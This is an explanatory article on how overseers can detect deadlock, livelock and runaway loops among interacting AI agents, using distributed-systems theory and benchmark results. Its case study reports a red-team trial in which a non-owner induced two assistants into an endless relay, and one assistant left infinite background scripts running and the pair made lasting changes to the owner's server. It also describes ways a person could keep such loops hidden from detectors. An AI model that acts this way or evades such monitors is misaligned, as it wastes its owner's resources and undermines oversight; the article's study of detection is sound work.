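# Detecting runaway loops and livelock among interacting AI agents

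## Deadlock, livelock and termination: the background

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running a search, editing a file or sending a message to another agent. Many systems now use several agents for one task. Often an orchestrator, which may itself be an agent, hands parts of the task to other agents (its sub-agents) and collects their results. The runtime is the ordinary software that runs the agents, delivers their messages and can record or stop them.

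Groups of agents can get stuck in ways that a single program cannot. Two agents may wait for each other forever. They may exchange messages for days and finish nothing, or keep starting further agents until the budget is gone. An overseer has to distinguish these states from slow progress, which is difficult because each agent can seem to be working normally when viewed alone. Most of the vocabulary for these problems comes from computer scientists who met the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s, when they studied programs that run side by side and communicate by messages.

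### Agent teams as distributed systems

A distributed system is a set of separate programs or machines that work together by exchanging messages. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that teams of agents have the same basic structure and share four properties with these systems. The first is independence. Each agent works from its own context (the text its model receives as input) and sees only part of the task and the team, much as a machine in a network has its own memory and no view of the whole. The second property, communication, follows from the first, since whatever one agent learns reaches another only in a message. The third is concurrency. Agents work at the same time, so one may act on information that another has already changed. The fourth is fallibility. Agents invent facts, stall or pass on wrong results, just as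 machines crash or return corrupted data.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) draws the same parallel. It compares a single agent to a process (a running program) and a cluster of agents on several machines to a distributed system, and it lists deadlock avoidance among the problems that come with this parallel.

Two of the four properties cause particular trouble for agents. A language model can take a long time to reply, and a file it read at the start may change before it answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for agents, argues that these long gaps make two old faults more likely: the stale read, where an agent works from an outdated copy, and the lost update, where it overwrites another agent's change. On fallibility, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately put faults into messages between agents. Across 29,000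 runs, 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal, so an overseer waiting for an error message would have missed them at the time.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also tested the analogy. They gave teams of one to five agents, all running the same model, coding jobs of twenty subtasks each. In some runs they assigned the subtasks in advance, and in others the agents discussed the work and chose their own. The teams with assigned work had a median speedup of 1.36 over a single agent. The self-organising teams had a median of 0.88, which is slower than one agent, and a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. They also had more "idle rounds", in which agents sent messages and spent money but completed no subtask, for instance because they were discussing what to do next. A team whose idle rounds never ended would be in livelock.

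These experiments measured speed, conflicts and overhead, but did not test whether methods for detecting deadlock carry over from machines to agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect. Agents write to each other in natural language, which is open to interpretation, while machines use fixed formats. Agents' failures are often errors of meaning, and they occur with some probability rather than in a well-defined pattern. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the meaning of messages can drift over many rounds without an obvious error at any single step, and finds no counterpart to this drift in the classical theory.

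How much this matters depends on what an overseer wants to know. Whether one agent sent a message and another received it doesn't depend on what the message means. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) use this separation in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. They treat every model call as a black box with an unpredictable result and reason only about who sends and who receives. The old theory seems most reliable for questions about sending and receiving. It is less reliable when a detector has to know what an agent is waiting for, or whether the latest draft is better than the one before.

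### A writer and a reviewer

Take two agents, a writer that drafts a text and a reviewer that accepts or rejects it. Four things can happen to them.

In the first case, the writer and the reviewer wait for each other. The writer sends an outline, and the reviewer replies that it will look at the full version. The reviewer is now waiting for a full draft, but the writer takes the reply as a promise of a full review and waits for that. This is a deadlock, a state in which every member of a group waits for another member, so none can proceed. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguishes communication deadlocks like this one, which come from a break in the flow of information, from resource deadlocks. In a resource deadlock, the writer might have locked the text while it waits for the style guide, and the reviewer might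 have locked the style guide while it waits for the text. *DPBench* (2026) studies circular waits of this second kind by testing agents on the dining philosophers, an old puzzle about diners who share forks.

Deadlocks can depend on timing, which makes them easy to miss in testing. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, an orchestrator needs a reviewer's critique before it takes the result from an executor, the agent that carries out the plan. The program works whenever the critique arrives first. But if the executor is quicker, an orchestrator that handles messages in order of arrival takes the result first, and the run can no longer finish as planned.

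In the second case, the writer keeps revising and the reviewer keeps rejecting the draft, first as too long, then as too thin, then as too long again. This is livelock, in which agents keep reacting to each other but make no progress. In one real example, two assistants answered each other for nine days. Müller gives the example of two warehouse machines that need the same shelf. Each backs away to let the other pass, then both return at the same moment and do it again. Müller also distinguishes livelock from oscillation, in which the same situations recur. Every oscillation that blocks progress is a livelock, but agents can be livelocked without repeating themselves. If the reviewer raises a new objection each time, for example, a detector that only looks for repeated text will miss the livelock.

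In the third case, the reviewer accepts the text, the writer files it, and the work ends. Termination is the state in which every agent is idle and no message that could wake one is in transit. The condition about messages is needed because, if the reviewer has just asked for one last correction and the request has not arrived, both agents are idle but the work will continue. Termination also resembles deadlock from outside, because the agents show no activity in either state. To tell them apart, an overseer must know whether either agent still needs something from the other.

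In the fourth case, each agent calls in a helper in every round, and every helper does the same. The two agents become four, then eight, and after ten rounds there are 2,048. A runaway loop is a repeating chain of actions that no effective limit will end. This one is an escalating loop, meaning that each round produces more activity, spending or change than the last. A runaway loop can also be steady, as when the writer and reviewer keep revising and rejecting with nothing to stop them. The difference matters for cost, because twenty rounds of revision and rejection produce forty messages, while twenty rounds of doubling produce more than two million agents. Some of the helpers in an escalating loop may still be doing work the task requires, but at a rate nobody intended to pay for.

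### A picture of the whole system

Deadlock and termination are conditions of the whole group, so no agent can establish them by looking only at itself. The overseer needs the global state, which consists of the states of all agents and all messages in transit. In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport explain why this is hard to obtain. A process can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives, and without a shared clock, the processes cannot all record at the same instant. Chandy and Lamport compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too wide for one picture, and the birds move while the photographers take several.

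The writer and the reviewer can illustrate the problem. Suppose only one of them may edit the draft at a time, and they pass the right to edit between them in a message. At noon an observer records that the writer holds the right. A second later the writer sends it to the reviewer. The observer then finds the message in transit and records that the reviewer does not have the right yet. The combined record shows two editing rights, one with the writer and one in transit, although only one ever existed.

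If the observer checks in a different order, it can miss the right to edit altogether. The observer checks the connection first and finds it empty. The writer then sends the message that carries the right, and the observer checks the two agents and finds that neither holds it. The notes now record two agents without permission to edit and no message that could bring it, which looks like a deadlock. An overseer who trusted the notes would raise a false alarm, even though the message arrives a moment later and the reviewer starts to edit as normal.

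Each note was accurate, but combining them produced an error. A consistent snapshot avoids this. It is a recorded global state in which every message marked as received is also marked as sent, and the connections hold exactly the messages sent but not yet received. Chandy and Lamport express the condition in numbers. For a connection from one process to another, let *n* be the number of messages the sender had sent when it recorded its state, and *m* the number the receiver had received when it recorded its own. Then *n* must be at least *m*, and the recorded content of the connection must be messages *m* + 1 to *n*. In the first faulty picture, *n* and *m* are both zero, so the connection should be empty, but the notes show a message in it. In the second, *n* is one and *m* is zero, so the connection should hold one message, but the notes show none.

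Chandy and Lamport cite an earlier judgement that many published algorithms for detecting deadlock and termination were incorrect or impractical. They suspect that one reason was a poor understanding of how local states relate to global ones.

Even a consistent snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at any one instant. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have passed through the state their snapshot records on its way from the state in which recording began to the state in which it ended. That is enough for detecting stable properties, which, once they hold in a global state, hold in every state the system can reach from there. Termination is the standard example. If the snapshot shows that all work has ended, then it has ended by the time the recording is complete. If the snapshot shows work still going on, the overseer learns only that the work had not ended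 when recording began, and it may have ended since.

Deadlock is stable, but as Chandy and Lamport note, only until someone breaks it. In an agent system, a user might message the stuck writer, or the runtime might restart it. Other conditions are not stable. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) considers agents that work on a mathematical problem together and revise their answers as they read each other's reasoning. They may agree at one moment and disagree at the next, so checking their answers once cannot show that they have reached a lasting agreement.

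Livelock only partly fits this scheme. A pair of agents that will never make progress is in a stable condition, and Chandy and Lamport allow for systems that keep sending messages after reaching one. But the overseer has to recognise the condition from the snapshot. That may be possible with a simple deterministic program, because its present state determines what comes next. A language model can answer the same text differently, so even a perfect record of the writer, the reviewer and every message between them does not determine whether the reviewer will accept the next draft.

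### Safety and liveness

Livelock is harder to establish than deadlock because of a general distinction between two classes of program properties. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which require that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which require that something must happen. The usual shorthand is that nothing bad happens and that something good eventually does.

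The computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. They describe a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. If a run breaks a safety property, then it has some finite opening part that no continuation can make satisfy the property. *P* is a liveness property if for every finite sequence of states α there is an infinite sequence β such that α followed by β satisfies *P*, which means the good thing can still happen after any finite opening part.

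By this definition, freedom from deadlock is a safety property, as Alpern and Schneider (1985) note in *Defining Liveness*, because there is an identifiable moment at which the writer and the reviewer become stuck. Termination and continued progress are liveness properties, and livelock violates liveness. Five hundred rejected drafts do not prove livelock, because the reviewer might accept the next one. With full knowledge of a program, one can sometimes prove that progress is impossible, but the variability of a language model's answers makes such a proof hard to obtain. A detector that only watches the exchange can gather evidence of livelock but cannot prove it.

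In practice, overseers can get around this by replacing the liveness property with a stricter safety property. "The reviewer eventually accepts a draft" becomes "the reviewer accepts a draft within ten rounds", and by the end of the tenth round the overseer knows whether the pair has met the requirement. Every limit on turns, time or money works this way. The drawback is that the overseer will also stop a pair that would have succeeded in round eleven. The approach suits escalating loops better, because a rule such as "never more than fifty agents" prohibits something that is unwelcome in itself, and a doubling group breaks it within five rounds.

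### Judging a detector

A detector's usefulness to an overseer depends partly on which failures it can detect and how often it raises false alarms, which are alerts on healthy runs. A test for silent agents may find a deadlock but will miss a livelock, in which no agent is silent. A writing agent that revises a text six times may be stuck, or it may be improving the text each time, in which case an alert would be a false alarm.

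The overseer must also consider how much of the system the detector has to observe and whose reports it relies on. Counting one agent's turns requires tracking a single number, but reliably detecting termination requires information about every agent and every message in transit, including messages that pass through tools or services the runtime does not control. Chandy and Lamport assume that connections lose no messages and that processes cooperate by recording their own states truthfully. An agent can report that it is idle when it is not, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it, and then even a flawless method will return the wrong answer.

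## Two assistants that answered each other for nine days: why livelock is hard to prove

In February 2026, researchers led from Northeastern University tried to trap two AI assistants in an endless exchange of messages. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt in one of eleven case studies from a two-week trial, in which twenty researchers probed a handful of assistants for weaknesses. The assistants ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, stored files and scheduled jobs. Two of them, Ash and Flux, shared a model and an owner. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, and the two could message each other on the chat service Discord.

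The first version of the paper reported that Ash and Flux had exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The current version reports that the exchange lasted about one hour, on 8 February, after which the assistants stopped the scheduled jobs that drove it. Between versions, the team checked its text against the logs. Shapira (2026), on the website *Agents of Chaos*, describes how a coding agent compared the case studies with the raw records, and Bau Lab's *Suggestions* page collects the corrections from such checks. The one-hour figure is better supported. The nine-day figure is still a useful illustration of a slow loop, and the difference between the two matters for detection.

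### Four attempts to start a loop

All four attempts came from a "non-owner", someone who could write to the assistants but had no authority over them. In the first, the non-owner asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at growing intervals for about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped.

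The second request was circular. Ash had to monitor a file and write the time of its latest check into that same file, so every check would change the file. Ash passed the job to two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. Both scripts were infinite loops. When the non-owner asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and create processes that were hard to stop. It left the two scripts running anyway and offered to build a larger version.

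For the third attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began to post its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

In the fourth attempt, the relay, the non-owner told each assistant to answer every message from the other with a comment and a further question, and started them off with a question about how agents coordinate. The instruction included no stopping condition. During the exchange, the assistants designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Shapira and colleagues count this job among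 the lasting changes to the owner's server, but they also report that the assistants stopped their relay jobs, and it is unclear whether this job was one of them.

The two scripts from the second attempt may be harder to notice than the relay. After Ash reported success, it was idle and had no incoming messages. An overseer who watched only the assistants and their messages would have concluded that the work had ended. The overseer would have had to inspect the processes running on the virtual machine to find the scripts, and check the list of scheduled tasks to find Flux's job.

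### Why an alarm on spending speed would miss the slow version

Spread over nine days, 60,000 tokens is about 280 an hour, or roughly 200 English words. An assistant that summarises one 20-page document uses more tokens in a minute than the relay would have used in a day. An alarm on the rate of token use has to be set above the rate of ordinary work, or it will sound all the time, so it would miss a loop this slow.

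The current version of the paper gives no token count. If the assistants had used the same 60,000 tokens in one hour, the rate would have been 216 times higher, and an alarm set at 10,000 tokens an hour would have sounded within ten minutes. A speed alarm can therefore catch or miss the same total, depending on how long the assistants take to use it.

A limit on total tokens avoids this dependence. With a limit of 50,000 per conversation, the runtime would have stopped the nine-day relay on the eighth day and the one-hour relay after 50 minutes. But neither kind of alarm covers the background scripts, which are ordinary shell programs that use processor time and disk space but no tokens.

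### The loop that was not a loop

The experiment came out of a mistake. The owner of Ash and Flux had earlier seen assistants replying back and forth, thought they were in an infinite loop, panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that every few messages a person had been prompting them to write more. Shapira and colleagues call the owner's response an overreaction.

This was a false alarm, even though the owner was a researcher who knew the system well. The messages probably looked much like those of the later relay, but the first exchange depended on a person and would have ended when that person lost interest. In the relay, each message was enough to trigger the next. An overseer could have told the two apart by counting how many messages the assistants had sent since a human last wrote. That count would have stayed low in the first incident and kept growing in the relay.

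To keep such a count, the runtime has to record who wrote each message and which message prompted it. The count also works only if the people involved act in good faith. A non-owner started the relay to waste resources, and such a person could reset the count by typing a word every few minutes.

One incident is not enough to tell how often owners make this mistake. Shapira and colleagues designed the study to show that failures can happen, and they did not try to estimate rates.

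### Whether the protocol was progress

Livelock requires an absence of progress, which is hard to prove here because the two assistants produced a coordination protocol and a reusable skill. A detector that counts new files as progress would have rated the relay as healthy for as long as files kept appearing.

But the owner had not asked for a protocol and was paying for the conversation. Shapira and colleagues treat the protocol as evidence that assistants may spend resources on unintended tasks. From the owner's point of view, the relay never made progress, unless the skill later saved work on something the owner wanted.

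The non-owner had told the assistants to keep responding, so every message they sent followed the instruction, and they failed only when they stopped. No message could complete the task, because each reply had to contain a question that called for another reply.

If an overseer accepts any goal that agents set for themselves, almost no activity will count as livelock, because a language model can always describe its latest output as a step towards something. The two assistants could be credited with a goal on this basis, since they turned an open-ended chat into a project. Other agents in the trial did similar things. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) reports that Doug, an assistant with a different owner, developed a proposal for communication between agents that no researcher had requested.

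The most workable standard for progress seems to be the task set by someone with authority over the agents. Judging whether a run is making progress therefore requires knowing its purpose, which is not in the message log. If two owners had identical logs of the relay, but one had asked for a coordination protocol and the other for a summary of the morning's e-mail, only the second owner's agents would be in livelock.

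### Progress within *k* steps

Even if the overseer has decided what counts as progress, a monitor that reads the log cannot refute the claim that progress will eventually come, no matter how long the relay has run. This follows from Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness.

A monitor can refute the claim that progress comes within *k* steps by using a single counter. It resets the counter to zero whenever it detects progress and adds one at every other step. If the counter reaches *k*, the run has violated the requirement. A limit on total turns is the crudest form of this monitor, because its counter never resets.

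A run that breaks the bounded claim may still be healthy, and a run that has satisfied it so far may enter a livelock at the next step, so changing *k* only trades one kind of error for the other. In the four attempts, a limit of five minutes would have cut off the third attempt about a minute before Flux ended it on its own. A limit of thirty minutes would have let the third attempt finish but stopped the relay halfway through.

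A simple model shows how the evidence builds up. Imagine that a reviewing agent in a healthy pair accepts each draft with probability 0.2, independently of what happened before. The chance that a healthy pair sees *k* rejections in a row is then 0.8 to the power *k*. For ten rounds this is about 11%, for twenty about 1.2%, and for thirty about 0.12%. Now suppose that 5% of all pairs are truly stuck and will never reach acceptance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given pair is stuck after *k* rejections is

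0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8^*k*).

After ten rejections, the probability that the pair is in livelock is only about 33%, so an overseer who stops every such pair will be wrong two times out of three. The probability rises to 82% after twenty rejections and 98% after thirty, but it never reaches 100%. These figures also depend on an acceptance rate, which the overseer would have to learn from earlier runs of the same kind and which may change when someone updates the model or sets a harder task.

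Sometimes a designer can prove that a run will end and does not need to choose a *k*. The usual method is to find a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. In the same trial, for example, the researchers first told an assistant to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, because the instruction had no end condition. The researchers eventually restricted it to unread messages. Each reply then reduced the number of unread messages by one, so the assistant had to run out of work if no new mail arrived.

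That last condition fails when the other party is an assistant following the same rule. Each reply lowers the count in one mailbox and raises it in the other. The total stays the same, so the two can continue forever. A proof for one agent therefore does not carry over to a pair.

### Finding a cycle without progress

Livelock can be proved for some programs, but the proof requires the program itself or a complete model of it, and the model must have a finite number of states. A model checker explores every state such a model can reach. In the model checker Spin, the user attaches a "progress" label to the points in the program where something useful happens, such as where a receiver accepts valid data. The system is in a progress state whenever at least one active process is at a labelled point, according to Spin's *np_* manual page. Spin then searches for a run that, from some moment on,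 never enters a progress state.

A finite search can detect such an infinite run if there are only finitely many states, because the run must visit one of them twice. The part between the two visits is a cycle, which the program can repeat indefinitely. So it suffices to look for a cycle that the program can reach from its start and that contains no progress state.

The writer and the reviewer make a small example with three states:

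| State | Possible next states | Progress label |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Reviewing | no |
| Reviewing | Drafting (if rejected), Accepted | no |
| Accepted | Drafting (the next chapter) | yes |

The model has two basic cycles. One runs from drafting to reviewing to accepted, the labelled state, and back to drafting. The other runs from drafting to reviewing and straight back. A tool can find the second cycle by deleting the labelled state and looking for a cycle among the states that remain. Drafting and reviewing still lead to each other, and the program starts in drafting, so the check fails. The path that the tool prints proves that the design allows endless rejection.

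Suppose the designers now add a counter that forces the reviewer to accept after three rejections. The counter is part of the state, so drafting after no rejections and drafting after one are different states. The model grows from three states to nine: four for drafting, four for reviewing and one for accepted, where the counter returns to zero. Every rejection leads to a state with a higher count, so the program can return to an earlier state only through acceptance. The check passes, and this time it proves that endless rejection is impossible.

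Spin's progress check covers only infinite runs, so a program that stops can pass it. In *correct use of progress label*, a forum question, a user puts a progress label on a statement that runs exactly once before the program ends. The user expects the check to fail because the program does not keep making progress, but it passes. The output in the question also shows that Spin had switched off its test for invalid end states, which finds deadlocks. A team of agents that froze after its first step could pass in the same way, so the designer has to run the deadlock test separately.

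A failed check also needs interpretation, because it shows only that the program can loop forever. Zhang (2025) argues in *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* that a loop is a livelock only if the program cannot escape it under fair scheduling. A run is fair in this sense if every process that could act infinitely often does so. If a writer keeps asking whether the review is ready while the scheduler never gives the reviewer a turn, fair scheduling ends the loop, because the reviewer gets its turn and finishes. Fair scheduling does not end the loop of drafting and reviewing, because both agents already act in every round. That loop would end if a reviewer that can accept infinitely often eventually does accept, but nothing in the way a language model works guarantees this.

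Model checking is also hard to scale because, as Zhang notes, the number of global states grows exponentially with the number of processes. Five processes with ten states each can have up to 100,000 global states, and ten such processes can have up to ten billion.

### A conversation does not return to an earlier state

Language-model agents pose a worse problem than size. The model's next output depends on its context, which contains the conversation so far, so the conversation is part of the state. If every step adds to that record, no state ever occurs twice and there is no cycle to find. A search for exact repeats of a state would find nothing even if two agents sent each other the word "thanks" until the budget ran out.

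An OpenClaw assistant's state includes more than the conversation. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the text files that shape each assistant's behaviour, which hold its personality, operating manual, long-term memory and daily logs. The runtime inserts some of these files into the model's context at every turn, and the assistant reads others when it starts work. The assistant can edit any of them. If it receives the same message on two different days, its log will therefore probably be different, and its instructions may be too.

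The number of states is finite, because a context has a maximum length and a disk has a maximum size, so an infinite run must eventually repeat a state. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 200,000, there are 10 to the power of one million possible full contexts, which is too many to rely on observing a repeat in practice.

Even an exact repeat would show only that the loop can continue, because a language model can answer the same text differently the next time.

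### Merging similar states

The obvious remedy is to treat states as the same when their differences don't matter. The three-state model above already does this, since "drafting" stands for every draft the writer could produce. With only a few groups of states, cycles reappear and the search works again. But the result now depends on the grouping, and with a poor one the search can report a livelock that isn't there or miss one that is.

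Grouping similar actions can make a run look like a cycle when it isn't one. In the first of the four attempts, Ash checked the files, found nothing new, waited and checked again. The gaps between the checks grew, and after about three minutes Ash concluded that the files were stable. If an overseer puts all of these checks into one group, the run looks like a loop without progress, because the grouping discards the length of the gaps, which showed that the run was approaching its end. Similarly, if a writer cuts a text from 1,500 words to 1,200 and then to 1,000, grouping the drafts as "rejected as too long" hides the progress, although the next draft may fit.

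Merging can also hide a cycle. Suppose a coding agent fixes a failing test with one edit, then adds and removes the same line forever. An overseer who groups all of these edits under "edited the code", and labels the group as progress because the first edit was useful, will see progress in every round even though the agent makes none after the first edit.

Labelling a group as progress only if every state in it is progress prevents this second error. If the diagram also includes every step the agents could take, any real livelock appears as a cycle of unlabelled groups, so the absence of such a cycle proves that progress will come. But a language model can produce almost any reply, so a complete diagram has to include an arrow for rejection after every review, and the check then finds a cycle in nearly every design that lacks a hard limit. This is a useful warning before a system runs, but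 it does not help an overseer decide whether the pair now in its ninth round is stuck.

To make that decision, the overseer has to group the states in an actual log, usually by how similar the messages are. The text-similarity detectors later tested on a stock-market assistant do this. But each message may closely resemble the one before it even when the last has nothing in common with the first. If the overseer merges every neighbouring pair, the whole conversation collapses into one group and looks like a standstill. Comparing each message with the first one instead makes the relay between Ash and Flux look like steady movement, from a question about coordination to a protocol to a finished skill.

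The participants also control the wording. Someone who wants to keep a relay going unnoticed could ask the assistants to choose a new topic every few rounds. The messages would fall into new groups, so a detector that looks for a return to an earlier group would not find one.

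## Five agents and five forks: detecting a circular wait

As soon as a deadlock begins, a record of which agents are waiting for which others contains a closed loop. Algorithms for finding such loops are more than forty years old. With language-model agents, the hard part is getting that record and deciding whether an agent that appears to be waiting is really unable to continue. Both problems arise in *DPBench*, a benchmark that tests agents on the dining philosophers problem. It first appeared in February 2026, and the current version reports results for five language models and a player that acts at random.

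### Five philosophers at a table

Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. At every step, each agent chooses to take its left fork, take its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. An agent that holds two forks at the end of a step eats, and the program returns both forks to the table. Each agent sees only the state of its two adjacent forks. A run lasts up to 30 steps.

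In simultaneous mode, all five agents choose at once, and if two reach for the same fork, the agent with the lower number gets it. In sequential mode, they act in turn, and each sees the result of the previous agent's action. Simultaneous mode can lead to deadlock because five copies of one model with the same instructions may all take the left fork first, leaving each agent with one fork and no second fork to take.

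The table gives the share of runs that the benchmark counted as deadlocks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Player | Runs per mode | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
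| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |

The models had instructions to avoid a state in which everyone holds one fork and waits forever. But in simultaneous mode, four of the five did clearly worse than random play, and GPT-5.2 was statistically indistinguishable from it. Random players do well because they rarely all make the same choice. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Comparisons between different rules for the same model are likely to stay valid longer.

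### What removed the deadlocks

Most of those comparisons use Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that got stuck most often, in simultaneous mode.

| Change | Runs | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
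| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
| Advice to vary the timing | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) |

A single round of messages made no measurable difference. In one round, every agent announces a plan before it has read the others' plans. If all five announce "left", each can change its mind but can't tell the others, so they may all switch to "right". Further rounds give them a chance to agree on who goes first. None of the 20 runs with three rounds deadlocked, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in six. Three rounds also took four to five times as many model calls per run.

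The rule about forks requires no extra calls. Agents with even numbers take their right fork first, and agents with odd numbers take their left. A circular wait at this table requires everyone to hold the fork on the same side, which cannot happen if all agents obey the rule. The rule is a form of resource ordering, the classical remedy in which everyone acquires shared resources in one fixed order. Suppose the agents are numbered 0 to 4, with each next number to the right of the last, and each fork has the number of the agent on whose right it lies. Every agent then first takes whichever of its two forks comes earlier in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. In a circular wait, each agent would hold one fork and want a later one. Going round the table, each fork would have to come later in the order than the one before, including the first fork when the circle closed, which is impossible.

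The advice to vary the timing has no such proof, because agents that wait a random number of turns can still reach for their forks at the same time. It also slowed the group to 0.275 meals per step, compared with 0.733 under the ordering rule. But the ordering rule divided the meals less evenly than any other condition. Preventing deadlock guarantees only that some agent can eat, so others may still go hungry.

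*DPBench* concludes that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. This seems too strong, because under the same protocol GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25% of runs and Gemini in 90%. The effect of group size is also hard to explain by symmetry. If identical agents get stuck because they all make the same choice, ten should get stuck nearly as often as five. If two groups of five each have a 90% chance of agreeing on a choice, and both groups agree on the same one, all ten agents will match 81% of the time. The benchmark found that ten agents got stuck in 10% of runs, so the larger table must have changed what the agents chose.

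### Drawing who waits for whom

A wait-for graph is a diagram with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for. When each of the five agents holds its left fork, agent 0 waits for agent 1, agent 1 waits for agent 2, and so on up to agent 4, which waits for agent 0. The arrows form a cycle, which for this kind of wait means deadlock.

The graph is easy to draw when the runtime allocates the shared resources. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to obtain a lock before they read or changed anything. In one case, an agent repaired services running a faulty version while another prepared a trial copy of one of those services. Both began by reading widely, which gave them shared locks on much of the system. The first agent then asked to change a service that the second had read, and the second asked to create something within the range that the first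 had read. These requests closed the cycle after about 16 seconds. A detector found it and aborted the second agent, which lost all its work and had to start again. The run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds the two agents needed working one after the other.

The locking system averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run across ten pairs of tasks, with ten runs each. Lyu and colleagues designed the pairs to conflict, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary work. But the cause they identify is common to many agents. These agents read far more than they change, and they would hold their locks through minutes of inference.

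Cycles of two agents, like this one, may be the most common. In *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases* (1987), Knapp reports that over 90% of cycles in typical database applications have length two. Nobody has established a comparable figure for agents. A runtime with access to all the waits can quickly check for cycles of any length. Before it adds an arrow from one agent to another, it follows the existing arrows from the second agent. If they lead back to the first, the new arrow would close a cycle. If each agent waits for at most one other, this check takes no more steps than there are agents.

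### Following a probe around the ring

Agents that belong to different companies, or run on different machines, may use separate runtimes, each with only its own part of the graph. Chandy, Misra and Haas solve this in *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (1983) with a probe, a message sent only for detection. It carries three numbers (*i*, *j*, *k*), which mean that the search concerns agent *i* and that the probe is travelling from agent *j* to agent *k*, for which *j* is waiting.

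Suppose each of the five philosophers has its own runtime, all five hold their left fork, and the search starts with agent 0.

1. Agent 0's runtime sends the probe (0, 0, 1) to agent 1's runtime.
2. Agent 1's runtime makes three checks. Agent 1 must itself be waiting, it must not yet have granted everything agent 0 asked for, and the runtime must not already have a note that agent 0 depends on agent 1. If all three hold, the runtime makes that note and sends (0, 1, 2).
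3. The next runtimes do the same and send (0, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 4).
4. Agent 4's runtime sends (0, 4, 0). The first and last numbers now match, so agent 0 depends on itself, and its runtime declares a deadlock after making the same checks.

With five agents, the search takes five messages, or 25 if every agent starts its own search. If agent 3 had still been working, its runtime would have discarded the third probe, and the search would have ended without an alarm.

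The notes keep the detector from becoming a runaway loop. A runtime that already has a note for agent 0 discards any further probe from the same search, so at most one probe travels along each arrow. When an agent resumes work, its runtime deletes the notes.

A search that starts before the cycle is complete stops at the agent that is still working, and Chandy and colleagues guarantee detection only for a search that begins once the cycle exists. Starting a search whenever an agent begins to wait is enough, because the last agent to join completes the cycle and its search goes all the way round it.

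This kind of search cannot find an agent that waits for one stuck in an endless computation. If a reviewer waits for a tester that repeats the same failing test forever, the graph has one arrow and no cycle. Chandy and colleagues note that recognising this case in general amounts to solving the halting problem, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. They therefore treat an agent as free to proceed if it waits for one that is still active.

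### Waiting for all replies or for any one

A philosopher needs both forks to eat. Likewise, an agent that needs every reply it has requested is stuck if any one of them can never arrive, so a cycle of such agents waiting on one another is a deadlock.

An alarm on a cycle can be false, however, when an agent can continue after any one of several replies. For example, a writer may need a verdict from either a reviewer or an editor. The reviewer is waiting for the writer, so the two form a cycle. But the editor is still reading, and its verdict would free the writer, who could then free the reviewer.

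Here a deadlock requires a knot. An agent is in a knot if every agent it can reach by following the arrows can also reach it. The writer can reach the editor, but no arrow leads back from the editor, so there is no knot. If the editor also starts to wait for the writer, the three agents form a knot. Chandy and colleagues state the full condition for a deadlocked group: every member is idle and waits only for other members, and no message between them is in transit. Their algorithm for this case sends at most one query along each arrow and at most one reply back, so the writer's group, with its four arrows, needs up to eight messages.

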